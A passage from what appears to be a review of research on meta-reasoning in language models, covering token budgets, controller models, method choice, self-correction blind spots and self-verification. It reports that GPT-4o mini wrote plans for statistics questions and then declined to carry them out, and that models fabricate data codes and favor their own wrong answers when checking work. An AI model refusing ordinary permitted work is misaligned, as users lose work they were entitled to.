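Only the 3B model became more selective. The 8B model's chains were about 31% shorter than STaR's on hard and easy questions alike. The same difference appears in the results for separate tasks. Compared with STaR, the 3B model cut its chains by 36% on school science but only 13% on logical deduction, the task with the longest chains. The 8B model cut them by 23% on school science and by about a third on the other tasks.

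In the first version of the paper, which used other models and the logarithmic penalty, all three models became more selective than STaR had made them. Mistral-7B wrote 125 tokens on hard questions and 32 on easy ones. The penalty may explain some of the difference, because a logarithmic penalty drops sharply when a short chain gets shorter, and easy questions tend to have short chains. The worked examples in the prompts probably helped too. De Sabbata and colleagues chose the examples so that their length matched the difficulty of the question, and expected the results to depend on that choice.

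They also tested the models on MMLU-CF, a set of exam-style questions from many subjects that was not used in training. The 3B model scored 29.5%, against 27.0% for STaR, with 36% fewer tokens. The 8B model scored 36.4%, against 40.2% for STaR, with 28% fewer tokens. The paper calls the methods' performance similar, and the error margins overlap, but the 8B model's loss of nearly four points is what you'd expect if it had learned to use fewer tokens without learning when doing so lowers accuracy.

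### Putting a budget on the whole exam

De Sabbata and colleagues' method applies a constant penalty per token, which the researchers choose. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) instead let the tradeoff arise from the task. Their model is given three mathematics problems at once and has to answer them in order, without going back, on a shared token budget. A token spent on the first problem isn't available for the third, so spending it means giving up whatever it could have contributed there.

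Before each solution, the model writes a tag predicting how long the solution will be: under 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more than 512. A fourth tag means it will skip the problem. Zhao and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on its own correct solutions, tagged with their real lengths, and on skips for problems it kept getting wrong. They then used reinforcement learning with a budget of 1,024 tokens, which is usually enough for two full solutions. The model earned a point for a problem only if both its answer and its length prediction were correct. Skipping earned nothing, but it saved tokens for later problems.

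The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, is very small. On exams that put the harder problems first, training raised its average score from 0.49 to 1.12 out of 3 with the 1,024-token budget, and from 0.15 to 0.93 with half that budget. GPT-4o-mini, a larger OpenAI model that the researchers only instructed to manage its budget, scored 1.27 with the full budget and 0.32 with half. The untrained Qwen model tended to use up the budget on the early problems, while the trained one kept more for later.

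It isn't clear how much of this improvement comes from predicting token use. Zhao and colleagues trained another copy of the model under the same budget without the tags, rewarding only correct answers. On the same exams, this copy scored slightly better than the full method with 1,024 tokens (1.19) but clearly worse with 512 (0.68). So the tags seem to help mainly when the budget is tighter than the one in training.

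Some of the improvement probably has nothing to do with budgeting. With 4,096 tokens, which should be plenty for three solutions, the trained model still earned 37.7% of the marks on these exams, compared with 21.3% for the original model. The gap was 16 points, down from 26 under the tightest budget.

The predicted and actual lengths agreed 87% to 92% of the time. This may be partly because the model writes the tag before the solution, so the tag can work as an instruction. A model that predicts a short solution and then keeps to that length will match its prediction, even if it had little ability to judge beforehand how long a solution the problem needed.

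### A separate controller

In *MetaCtrl*, Wen, Han and colleagues (2026) object to deciding in advance how much thinking a question needs. They argue that this is hard to judge from the question alone, because it depends on who is solving it and how the work is going. Their method leaves the reasoning model unchanged and trains a second, smaller model with four billion parameters to monitor it. This is unusually close to Nelson and Narens's scheme, because the object level and the meta level are separate models.

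The reasoning model pauses at the ends of paragraphs, and the controller reads everything written so far. The controller never contributes to the solution itself. It either lets the model continue or adds a short prompt telling it to reason more concisely, skip unnecessary steps, or stop and give its answer.

Wen and colleagues trained the controller by comparing several attempts at the same problem. A wrong answer scores −1, however short it is. A right answer scores 1 plus a bonus of up to 0.5 for brevity:

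bonus = 0.5 × (longest correct attempt − this attempt) / (longest correct attempt − shortest correct attempt)

If three attempts reach the right answer in 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, they score 1.5, 1.25 and 1. The controller can't gain by cutting the reasoning short if that makes the answer wrong, and when every attempt at a problem fails, length doesn't affect its score.

The controller was trained with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and it raised that model's average accuracy on four mathematics and science benchmarks from 53.3% to 59.0% while cutting token use by 47.3%. It also worked with models that weren't used in its training. Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 71.0% to 74.1% with about half the tokens, and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's accuracy stayed at about 62% with 45.6% fewer tokens. Accuracy can rise with fewer tokens because reasoning models sometimes reach the right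 answer and then change it to a wrong one.

The AIME results deserve less weight. The 7B model improved from 50.0% to 56.7%, which is two more questions out of 30. Wen and colleagues also tried raising the reward for a correct answer from 1 to 1.5, which should, if anything, have made the controller more careful. The AIME score fell to 40.7%, although the score on MATH-500, a much larger set of competition problems, rose slightly.

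The controller seems to adapt to difficulty. MATH-500 sorts its problems into five levels of difficulty, and the controller let the model continue at 65.8% of its decisions on the easiest level and 77.2% on the hardest. It stopped the model at 15.0% of decisions on the easiest level and 5.0% on the hardest. Before training, it had told the model to hurry nearly all the time, even on the hardest problems. Being good at reasoning evidently doesn't make a model good at judging when another model should stop. Wen and colleagues gave the same job to five much larger models without training them for it, and all five lowered accuracy on MATH-500. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna cut it from 85.2% to 76.4%, mostly by rushing the model through difficult problems.

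Deciding whether to keep thinking also takes computation, which is a practical version of the old regress. Wen and colleagues count only what the reasoning model writes, both in the lengths they report and in the reward. But the controller is another network that has to run at every pause, and it isn't small compared with a 7B model. They report that the whole system is still faster than the reasoning model alone with the same amount of memory, so the controller apparently saves more time than it uses, even though its training reward didn't count that time.

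### Is a trained habit meta-reasoning?

None of these models calculates the value of computation when answering a question. They rely on tendencies learned in training, and one could argue that a tendency to write less is no more meta-reasoning than a journalist's habit of keeping to 800 words.

Russell and Subramanian's answer to the regress suggests that a language model doesn't have to calculate explicitly whether to keep thinking. If every decision about thinking needed further thought, nobody would ever start, so at some point a system has to decide by habit. People do this too when they judge an answer by how easily it came to mind, and it would be strange to hold a language model to a stricter standard. The habit only has to respond to the things that make thinking worthwhile.

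By that standard, the evidence for De Sabbata and colleagues' 8B model is weak. The model already wrote more on hard questions after STaR, and the new training only shortened all its responses in proportion. The evidence for the 3B model is stronger, because its responses got shorter mostly where a chain of thought wasn't needed.

A good habit should also adjust to how scarce tokens are. De Sabbata and colleagues' models were trained with one fixed penalty per token, which can't be changed when the models are used. The MetaCtrl controller has the same limitation. Zhao and colleagues' model takes its budget from the prompt and performed fairly well with budgets it hadn't trained on, so in this respect it comes closest to Russell and Wefald's idea.

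Difficulty is also an imperfect guide to the value of thinking. A long chain of thought is wasted on a question that a model can answer at once, and on one that it will get wrong however long it thinks. Thinking is most valuable on the questions in between. A model that uses most of its tokens on problems it can't solve would get full marks on a test that only checks whether models write more on harder problems. Zhao and colleagues' model can skip such problems, but it has to decide before doing any work on them, so it can't try a problem for a few lines and then give up.

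## Meta-reasoning as choosing a method before solving

In the fifth meaning of meta-reasoning, the meta level picks the method or makes the plan, and the object level does the calculations and looks up the facts. A model can judge correctly how much effort a problem needs and still waste that effort on the wrong method. For example, the bat-and-ball puzzle takes two lines of algebra, but a model that guesses prices and checks them might need a dozen tries.

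This view comes from older programs that solved problems using explicit rules. In 1979, Alan Bundy and two colleagues described a program that solved mechanics problems, using meta-level inference to guide the search for a solution and object-level inference to work out the steps. Bundy later applied the distinction to language models with Nick Ferguson, Liane Guillou and Kwabena Nuamah in *Evaluating the Meta- and Object-Level Reasoning of Large Language Models*. They claim only that one can look for both kinds of reasoning in the text a language model writes, not that the model has two separate parts.

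### Planning an answer and carrying it out

The researchers built Franklin, a set of 400 questions about national statistics such as population and energy use. Each question comes with an explanation in steps, and each step has a label for its level. One question asks which country in Eastern Europe had the highest energy consumption in 2019:

| Step | Level |
|---|---|
| Decide that a list of Eastern European countries is needed | Meta |
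| Find the ten countries | Object |
| Decide that each country's 2019 energy consumption is needed | Meta |
| Find the figures | Object |
| Compare them | Object |
| Decide that the country with the highest figure is the answer | Meta |

One paper tested four small models on 64 questions from Franklin and 64 from each of three other datasets, including GSM8K. In one study the models simply answered, while in another they wrote a plan and then carried it out. People recruited online rated the responses.

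Raters found a rational plan in 95% of the three open models' responses to Franklin questions and in 83% of those from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. When the models had to answer directly, they left between 53% and 88% of the Franklin questions unanswered. Planning first reduced this share to between 5% and 33% for the open models but raised it to 100% for GPT-4o mini, which wrote plans and then declined to carry them out. The researchers suspect that OpenAI's safety measures caused the refusals.

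These failure rates count only missing answers. The models had to supply the statistics from memory, so a model that couldn't recall ten countries' energy figures was arguably right to decline. Some of the models that answered invented data or got the arithmetic wrong. One worked out 12,600,000 × (1 − 0.002) as 12,492,000 instead of 12,574,800. The raters also judged only whether a plan seemed sensible, so a plan they approved could still lead to a wrong answer.

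In *Exploring the Meta-level Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Ferguson, Bundy and Nuamah (2026) gave models 22 tools, mostly for looking up World Bank data and doing arithmetic. For each question, they listed the essential actions, meaning the tool calls that a sound answer requires. They then measured precision, the share of a model's calls that were essential, and recall, the share of the essential actions that the model took.

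Qwen3-32B answered 84% of the questions correctly, with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.81. Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model, answered only 39% correctly, with a precision of 0.33, because it made up the codes for the statistics it needed. When Ferguson and colleagues removed the arithmetic tools, accuracy fell by about 10 points even for Qwen3-32B. So the better models could plan, and could carry out most of the plan when they had a source for the facts, but they were still weak at doing arithmetic in text.

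Each of these questions has essentially one sensible plan, though, so the test shows whether a model can break a question into steps but gives little evidence of whether it can choose between methods.

### Picking from a list of methods

In 2024, Gao and colleagues proposed Meta-Reasoning Prompting, a technique that has a model choose a reasoning method before solving a problem. The prompt includes short descriptions of seven methods, taken from the abstracts of the papers that introduced them. The model rates each method's suitability for the problem from 1 to 7, then uses the one it rated highest.

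One of their test tasks was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Given 1, 2, 4 and 7, the model rated an ordinary chain of thought at 3, because it follows a single line of reasoning. It gave 6 to Tree-of-Thoughts, a method that explores several lines and backtracks from dead ends. (One solution is 2 × (1 + 4 + 7).)

With GPT-4, choosing a method first was not the best approach on any of the seven tasks, but it was second best on four. Gao and colleagues report that it averaged 77.2%, compared with 72.5% for always using Tree-of-Thoughts, the best single method. The task scores in their table average 73.1% and 69.5%, so the lead is a little smaller than they report.

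According to the same table, GPT-4 would have averaged about 67% by picking one of the seven methods at random, and 77.6% by using whichever method turned out best on each task. Its actual choices were better than chance, but achieved less than half of the possible gain over always using Tree-of-Thoughts. GPT-3.5 averaged 49%, only two points better than random choice. Always using a method in which the model plays several experts working together would have averaged 52%.

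*Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models* (2025) found that an oracle that always picked the best strategy for each logic problem would have raised accuracy by up to 40 percentage points. This is probably too optimistic a target for a real chooser. When a model tries a problem in several ways, one attempt may succeed by luck, and the oracle's score counts that success as a good choice of strategy.

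Yoran and colleagues built a meta-reasoner that composes its answer from several finished attempts, rather than choosing a method before solving.

Extra reasoning chains helped more on some datasets than on others. The meta-reasoner's largest gain over a majority vote was on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document. Given the same five chains, the vote scored 51.3 and the meta-reasoner scored 57.0. The meta-reasoner scored 56.4 with only one chain, so nearly all of the gain came from having a second model read the reasoning and write the answer. The extra chains made more difference on StrategyQA, whose questions leave the required steps unstated. The meta-reasoner scored 70.0 with one chain and 73.6 with five, compared with 72.2 for the vote.

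### Meta-R1: a small model directing a larger one

In *Meta-R1*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2025) used a DeepSeek reasoning model with 14 or 32 billion parameters for the object level and an ordinary Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 or 3 billion for the meta level.

Before the reasoning starts, the small model lists the problem's given information, goal and any constraints, and labels the problem easy, medium or difficult. The label guides the choice among three methods: a full chain of thought, a chain of brief notes, or no written thinking.

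While the large model works, a program counts certain words and symbols in every five paragraphs. Some, such as "therefore" and the equals sign, suggest calculation, and others, such as "wait" and "maybe", suggest doubt. If either kind is frequent enough, the small model checks the passage for mistakes or for reasoning that goes in circles. It can then insert advice into the large model's chain of thought. This trigger probably isn't very selective, because one "but" or two equals signs would set it off in a passage of 300 tokens.

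In the last stage, the program cuts off the reasoning after 30 of these passages for a medium problem or 40 for a difficult one, and makes the large model answer.

On GSM8K, MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME, the 14B model averaged 84.0% alone and 87.0% with the 3B model directing it, while using 31% fewer tokens. The 32B model improved from 87.4% to 89.5% with 24% fewer tokens. The paper also reports a gain of up to 27.3%, but this is the relative improvement on the 30 AIME questions, where Meta-R1 scored 70% and a weak competing method scored 55%.

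Dong and colleagues then removed each stage in turn from the version with the 14B model and the 1.5B director:

| Version | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three stages | 95.9% | 691 | 94.5% | 2,903 |
| Without planning | 95.7% | 983 | 94.2% | 3,307 |
| Without checks during the work | 94.5% | 650 | 93.8% | 2,770 |
| Without the length limit | 95.8% | 971 | 94.4% | 3,096 |

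Choosing the method in advance mostly saved tokens. It added only 0.2 or 0.3 points of accuracy, less than the checks during the work added. Soft Thinking got similar results without a separate meta level. It changes how a single model reasons, and it brought the 32B model to 89.2% with about as many tokens as Meta-R1.

### The Meta-Reasoning Agent

Choosing a method once is less useful for work that takes hundreds of steps, because the best next move depends on what has already happened. An agent writing a proof might have a promising argument that rests on one unproved lemma. It could try to prove the lemma, have the rest of the argument checked, or start again.

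Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, built an agent that treats each of these choices as a reasoning task in its own right. The researchers work at Meta, and call their system the Meta-Reasoning Agent. A controller decides what to do, and workers do it. Both run on the same language model. The controller repeats four stages:

1. Assess: it reads the workers' new results and updates a short account of what the run has established.
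2. Propose: it lists possible next jobs. It isn't told the remaining budget at this point, so that it doesn't rule out expensive ideas too early.
3. Evaluate: it weighs each job's likely benefit against its cost and the remaining budget, which is a rough, verbal version of the value of computation.
4. Dispatch: it writes the workers' instructions and picks which earlier results each of them will see, or submits an answer.

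All results go into a memory that the controller can search. Each stage starts afresh from a short summary, so the controller doesn't have to reread the whole history.

For comparison, Dahal and colleagues built a Direct Control Agent with the same model, kind of workers and limit on model calls. It chooses each action in a single call, with the full history as input. The limit was 1,200 calls per problem on ProgramBench and 100 on the other benchmarks, including the controllers' own calls.

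The four benchmarks were IMO ProofBench-Advanced (30 olympiad-style proofs), ARC-AGI-2 (120 puzzles about patterns in coloured grids), LongCoT-mini (507 problems that need long chains of steps) and ProgramBench (200 programs to rebuild from their documentation and a working copy). Each cell gives the score under direct control and then with the Meta-Reasoning Agent, in per cent:

| Model | ProofBench | ARC-AGI-2 | LongCoT-mini | ProgramBench |
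|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7 → 91.3 | 77.5 → 84.2 | 53.5 → 62.7 | 46.9 → 48.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3 → 94.6 | 75.8 → 79.2 | 64.7 → 65.1 | 63.7 → 71.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.0 → 80.2 | 77.5 → 80.0 | 65.3 → 66.5 | 65.3 → 67.2 |

The average gain was between 3.6 and 4.2 points on every benchmark. Some individual gains were tiny. GPT-5.5 solved only about two more of the 507 problems on LongCoT-mini, and Opus 4.8 solved three more of the 120 puzzles on ARC-AGI-2. But the Meta-Reasoning Agent scored higher in all 12 comparisons, which would be unlikely if the design made no difference. On ProgramBench it also beat the companies' own coding agents, OpenAI's Codex (71.5% to 58.0%) and Anthropic's Claude Code (67.2% to 65.5%).

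The extra deliberation leaves fewer calls for the workers, since every round uses at least four before any worker starts. With only 400 calls on ProgramBench, Opus 4.8 scored 56.6% as a Meta-Reasoning Agent and 62.7% under direct control. The Meta-Reasoning Agent also did worse on LongCoT-mini's chess problems, apparently because further checking led it to abandon correct answers.

Part of the benefit came from finding more correct solutions. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of ProofBench runs that contained a correct proof at some point rose by 20 percentage points. The controller's verdicts also separated correct from incorrect proofs with an AUROC of 0.88, while the workers' confidence in their own proofs had an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than chance.

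### Is the ability in the model or the scaffolding?

Researchers call the program around a model its scaffolding. Both sides of each comparison in the table used the same model, so in one sense the gains must come from the scaffolding. But the model makes the judgement about which lemma needs checking when the scaffolding prompts it to, so the four stages may be drawing out an ability the model already had.

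The Meta-Reasoning Agent may also do better partly because it does more work. Both agents had the same budget, but with GPT-5.5 on ProgramBench, the Direct Control Agent stopped after using about 18% of its calls, while the Meta-Reasoning Agent used nearly all of its calls with every model. The prompts probably contributed to this. On ProgramBench, the Meta-Reasoning Agent is told not to stop until it has met a list of conditions, while the Direct Control Agent is just told to finish when the program is ready. More work isn't the whole explanation, since the Direct Control Agent with Opus 4.8 doubled its calls as the budget grew and gained only 2.6 points. Still, the experiments lack an obvious comparison, a Direct Control Agent with equally strict instructions about stopping.

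Dahal and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison changes the stages, the short account and the memory all at once, so it can't show which of them matters. One could test whether the model's judgement matters by keeping the whole loop but picking at random from the proposed jobs. If the scores stayed about the same, the loop would explain them rather than the model's judgement. The Meta-Reasoning Prompting results allow a rough version of this test, in which GPT-4's choices beat random ones by about six points.

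Another test is to change only the model that directs the workers and keep the workers and the loop the same, as Dong and colleagues did with Meta-R1. Going from a 3B to a 14B director added just 0.1 points with the 14B reasoning model, which suggests that the routine of checks and limits matters more than the director's skill. However, they ran this test on GSM8K and MATH-500, where scores were already around 95% and had little room to rise. In the MetaCtrl experiments by Wen and colleagues, by contrast, five large untrained models lowered accuracy when they acted as the controller and a small trained one raised it, so the controller's judgement clearly mattered in that system.

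*Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026) tested whether models still change their method to suit the problem without scaffolding. It used logic puzzles in which a model had to work out which pair of variables fitted a series of trials. With fewer than about four variables, DeepSeek and Qwen models mostly checked the possible pairs one by one. With more variables, they moved towards going through the trials in turn and eliminating candidates, which is sensible when there are many pairs to check. The switch also depended on how easily the puzzle's rule allowed candidates to be eliminated, so the models weren't responding only to the number of variables. Another language model classified the methods, so some classifications may be wrong. But since no controller told the models to switch, they seem able to make at least this simple kind of method choice themselves.

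## Does judging others' reasoning show that a model can check its own?

The grading benchmarks MR-GSM8K and MR-Ben test whether a model can find errors in solutions that other models wrote. A model that does well on them may still miss its own mistakes, which would mean that grading is not one general skill. It may treat text it has already written as correct and continue from it, or it may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error. For example, suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. A model that misreads "a dollar more" as "a dollar" will answer that the ball costs ten cents, and may approve that answer later because it misreads the question again.

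Presenting a model's answer as someone else's would help it find errors if the only problem is that it accepts its own text too readily, but not if it misreads the question every time.

### Early findings

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues studied whether models could improve their answers without outside feedback. The models struggled to correct their reasoning, and revising sometimes lowered their accuracy.

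Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, treated finding an error and fixing it as separate abilities. They gave models chains of thought for tasks such as sorting words and tracking swapped objects. The models were generally poor at finding a mistake, but could often correct the answer when given its location. Tyen and colleagues suggested that difficulty finding errors was the main obstacle to self-correction.

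These results don't show whether a model's ability to find an error depends on who made it. Testing this requires showing the model the same error twice, once as its own and once as someone else's.

### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) places an identically worded error in either the user's message or the model's own reply. In the first condition, the user's message contains both the question and a wrong answer, such as 3 for 1 + 1. In the second, the user asks only the question, and Tsui writes the wrong answer into the beginning of the model's reply and lets the model continue.

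The benchmark has 286 trivial questions, 1,313 GSM8K problems with planted errors, and 448 harder mathematics problems with errors that language models really made. These are the average rates, in per cent, at which 14 open models without reasoning training reached the right answer:

| Questions | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's reply | Error in the model's reply, followed by "Wait" |
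|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 91.0 | 49.9 | 95.7 |
| GSM8K | 88.1 | 18.3 | 79.6 |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 |

Tsui calls the gap between the first two conditions the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

The blind spot is 0 if the model recovers equally often from the user's errors and those in its own reply, and 1 if it never recovers from those in its own reply. On the trivial questions, Claude Sonnet 4 recovered from 99.7% of the user's errors but only 42.7% of those in its own reply, so its blind spot was 1 − 0.427/0.997, or 57.2%. Its blind spot was about a third on each of the other two sets, and averaged 41.4% across all three. The 14 open models averaged 64.5%.

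Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the open models' average blind spot by 89.3%, to about 7%. The word contains no information about arithmetic, so the models must already have been able to correct most of these errors but didn't without the prompt.

But planted errors may be unlike the ones a model makes itself, so Tsui also collected mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models in the user's message. The blind-spot formula isn't useful here because the models had corrected none of these errors in their own replies. When shown the errors this way, the models got between 4.3% and 10.8% of the answers right, depending on the model and the type of question. Tsui treats this as a minimum for the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch, though some of the successes may be due to luck on a second attempt.

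Moving the error to the user's message got these small models to correct most of the planted errors but at most about a tenth of the real ones. A blind spot of 64.5% therefore doesn't mean models could catch 64.5% of their own mistakes if they saw them as someone else's.

### Why a model might overlook errors in its own reply

Tsui's main explanation is that models rarely see self-correction in training. In five collections of example answers commonly used to train chat models, most answers contained no words that signal a change of mind, such as "Wait" or "Hmm". In two large collections of text from reasoning models, the typical answer contained 30 such words in one collection and 170 in the other.

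To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning with corrections, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. Over 98% of the examples weren't about mathematics, but the model improved on the mathematics problems too, so it seems to have learned a general habit of correcting itself. The blind spot shrank partly because the model got worse at correcting the user's errors on two of the three sets. But it improved much more at correcting errors in its own reply, for example from 13.6% to 61.9% on the trivial questions.

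Tsui also compared the hidden states of two small models between the conditions. The average difference gave a direction that represents whose turn the error is in. Shifting Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states along this direction, towards the state for a user's error, raised its recovery rate on GSM8K from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%, compared with 65.2% when the error was in the user's message. "Wait" hardly moved the models along this direction, so it apparently works in some other way.

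Moving the error also changes the model's task from continuing a reply to responding to a finished message. Tsui can't separate the two effects, and so describes the finding as being about conversational role rather than authorship.

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's ability to reject a false claim depends on where the claim appears. They planted a claim such as 5 × 16 = 96 in a model's own thoughts and asked it to audit its reasoning. In other versions, they also repeated the claim in a user's message, a tool's output or a block of stored memory. Llama-3.3-70B never explicitly rejected the false arithmetic when the claim appeared only in its thoughts, but did so in 86.7% of cases when the claim also appeared in memory. Repeating the claim in at least one of these other places produced a significant improvement in 10 of 12 combinations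 of model and task, though each combination had only 30 problems.

Repetition alone doesn't explain this, because repeating the claim inside the model's thoughts barely helped. Setting it apart with neutral markers helped somewhat. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 16.7% of the claims in its thoughts, up to 40% when they were repeated inside neutral markers, and 70% when they were in memory. Chen and colleagues conclude that models have trouble treating a piece of their own reasoning as a separate claim that they can reject.

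However, the labels made little difference to the final answers. The models often recalculated the right answer without mentioning the false claim, so a model that doesn't point out an error may not have relied on it.

### Does generating an error hide it?

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical explanation. As a model writes, it updates its hidden state at every step, and a disturbance in that state can carry over to the next. If the matrix J_t describes what step t does to a small disturbance, the effect of T steps is:

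F = J₁ × J₂ × … × J_T

The spectral radius of F, written ρ, is the size of its largest eigenvalue. If ρ is below 1, applying F repeatedly makes every disturbance fade, and if it is above 1, some disturbances grow. Petrova and Vejsiu argue that a blind spot occurs exactly when ρ is at least 1, because the model's own error then makes the wrong continuation look at least as likely as the right one.

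Their measurements fit this pattern. Two ordinary models had ρ values of 1.31 and 1.22 and blind spots above 60%, while two reasoning models had values of 0.81 and 0.74 and blind spots below 10%. But the models also differed in training, so Tsui's explanation fits the data too.

The theory has more serious problems with "Wait". It predicts that a word will restore self-correction if its relative effect on the hidden state exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). When ρ is above 1, this threshold is negative, so any word should work, and Petrova and Vejsiu themselves call the threshold vacuous in that range. They match Tsui's result by setting ρ to 0.95, a value at which their theory predicts no blind spot. Also, Tsui wrote the errors into the models' replies in the main experiment, so the act of generating a token can't have caused the blind spot there.

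### When the model doesn't know who wrote the answer

If role were the only problem, a model should judge its own answers fairly when it isn't told who wrote them. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six in a fresh conversation, with the author hidden.

All six models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than wrong answers from others, even after the researchers accounted for how lenient each model was and how convincing its errors were. The odds were 2.32 to 8.53 times higher. At those odds, a model that would accept half of a set of wrong answers from others would accept between 70% and 90% of them if they were its own.

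Shared misunderstandings probably explain much of this. When the models answered the question again without seeing the wrong answer, they gave the same answer or a compatible one 79% of the time. The models were fairly small and worked with images, which may be harder to check than arithmetic.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared self-checking with checking others across nine benchmarks, including GSM8K, Sudoku and science questions. They measured how much a checker would help if a model kept trying until the checker accepted an answer:

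gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

If a model gets 60% of its answers right and 75% of the ones it accepts are right, the gain is 15 points.

Models that were better at solving problems were also more accurate checkers overall, which supports the idea of a general skill. But they accepted more wrong answers from themselves or their own model family, and slightly fewer from other families. Self-checking brought the smallest gains, and better solvers gained no more from it than weaker ones. In the two Qwen families where Lu and colleagues could compare models before and after reasoning training, the training made models more useful for checking other families' work and less useful for checking their own. A developer who only tested how well the models graded other models' solutions would have missed this decline.

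The gains may be small because reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem, not because they monitor themselves badly. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already caught its easy mistakes, the remaining ones are those it is least able to detect.

A strong model's errors can also be hard for other models to detect. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at detecting errors in its own solutions than in those of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini's errors were also the hardest for GPT-5 to detect, so Gemini's result may not reflect a bias towards its own work.

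### Newer models

Tsui found that the blind spot for planted errors was small in reasoning models and sometimes negative, meaning that they recovered more often from errors in their own replies than from errors in a user's message. On GSM8K, the blind spot was 68.9% for Llama-3.3-70B and −3.1% for a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Qwen3-32B recovered from 89.4% of the errors in its own replies with extended thinking on and 4.5% with it off.

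*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) gave Tyen and colleagues' error-finding test to reasoning models and concluded that these models can now identify and reason about their own errors. But the test supplies the faulty reasoning, so it measures how well models grade reasoning that isn't their own.

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared planted errors with natural ones. They inserted errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the thinking of four small and medium-sized reasoning models. The three DeepSeek-R1 models openly corrected fewer than 6% of the planted errors on GSM8K. Yet in 55% to 78% of cases, their thinking ended with a wrong answer but their final answer was right.

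This recovery was rare when no errors were planted. According to Phan and colleagues' figures, when a model's thinking on a GSM8K problem reached a wrong conclusion, its final answer was right only about 5% to 11% of the time. The figures exclude mistakes that the models fixed while still thinking, but they suggest that models recover much more easily from an error someone else planted than from a wrong conclusion they reached themselves.

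Asking a model to revise its work is more useful than it was in 2023, at least on some tasks. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models without outside feedback. One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, which are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and it changed no correct answers to wrong ones. On expert-level exam questions, which are much harder to check, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.6% of its answers but changed 9.3% from right to wrong, so it evidently could barely tell which answers needed changing.

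Fixing an error can also be harder than Tyen and colleagues' result suggests. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), four fairly small open models solved fewer than 40% of problems even when given the location of the error. The study still identifies poor monitoring as the main obstacle.

### What you can infer from a grading score

A high grading score shows that a model can recognize the kinds of errors in the test. This makes it more likely that the model could catch similar errors in its own work, especially if it has had reasoning training or is prompted to look for them. But the score gives little information about the errors the model itself makes. A strong model could catch all of MetaMath-7B's mistakes in MR-GSM8K and still make other kinds of errors that the test doesn't include.

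A fair test of self-checking would use the model's own right and wrong answers, hide who wrote them, and have other models judge the same answers. Comparing the verdicts would show whether the other models also struggle to spot the errors or only the model that made them does. A further test could leave the answers in the model's own reply to see whether it checks them without being asked.

For now, it's safer to have a different model do the checking. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026), a model was less than twice as likely to approve its own answer when it was right as when it was wrong. If half of its answers are right, its approval raises the chance that an answer is right from 50% to less than 67%. A stronger model could choose well among the same answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) got good results without relying on one strong checker, by choosing the answer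 that several independently trained models agreed on. When a single model judged its own candidate answers, it achieved almost none of the possible improvement and made the results worse on some benchmarks.

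## Do a model's self-judgements draw on its own internal states?

The models that Barkan and colleagues tested could have predicted their success on programming tasks using something internal, such as how widely they spread probability over possible answers. They could instead have identified tasks that language models tend to fail, which any other model could do from the same text.

Philosophers use "privileged access" for a way of knowing one's own mind that nobody else has. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) give hunger as an example in *In-Context Neurofeedback*. You know you're hungry without watching your own behaviour, while other people have to infer it from your face or what you tell them.

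Researchers test whether a model has privileged access to its own states by giving a second model the same information and comparing how well each predicts the first model's behavior. If the second model does equally well, the first model's self-predictions are not evidence that it used private information.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) applied this test to earlier work suggesting that a model could identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. According to Aoki and colleagues' summary, models generally reported a high temperature when prompted for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when prompted for a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. Other models shown the same prompt and sentence judged the temperature just as well.

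The claim that a network contains a signal of likely error is separate from the claims that the model can report that signal and that the model uses it. Researchers may find a signal that never affects the model's statements, and a model may act on a signal it can't describe.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

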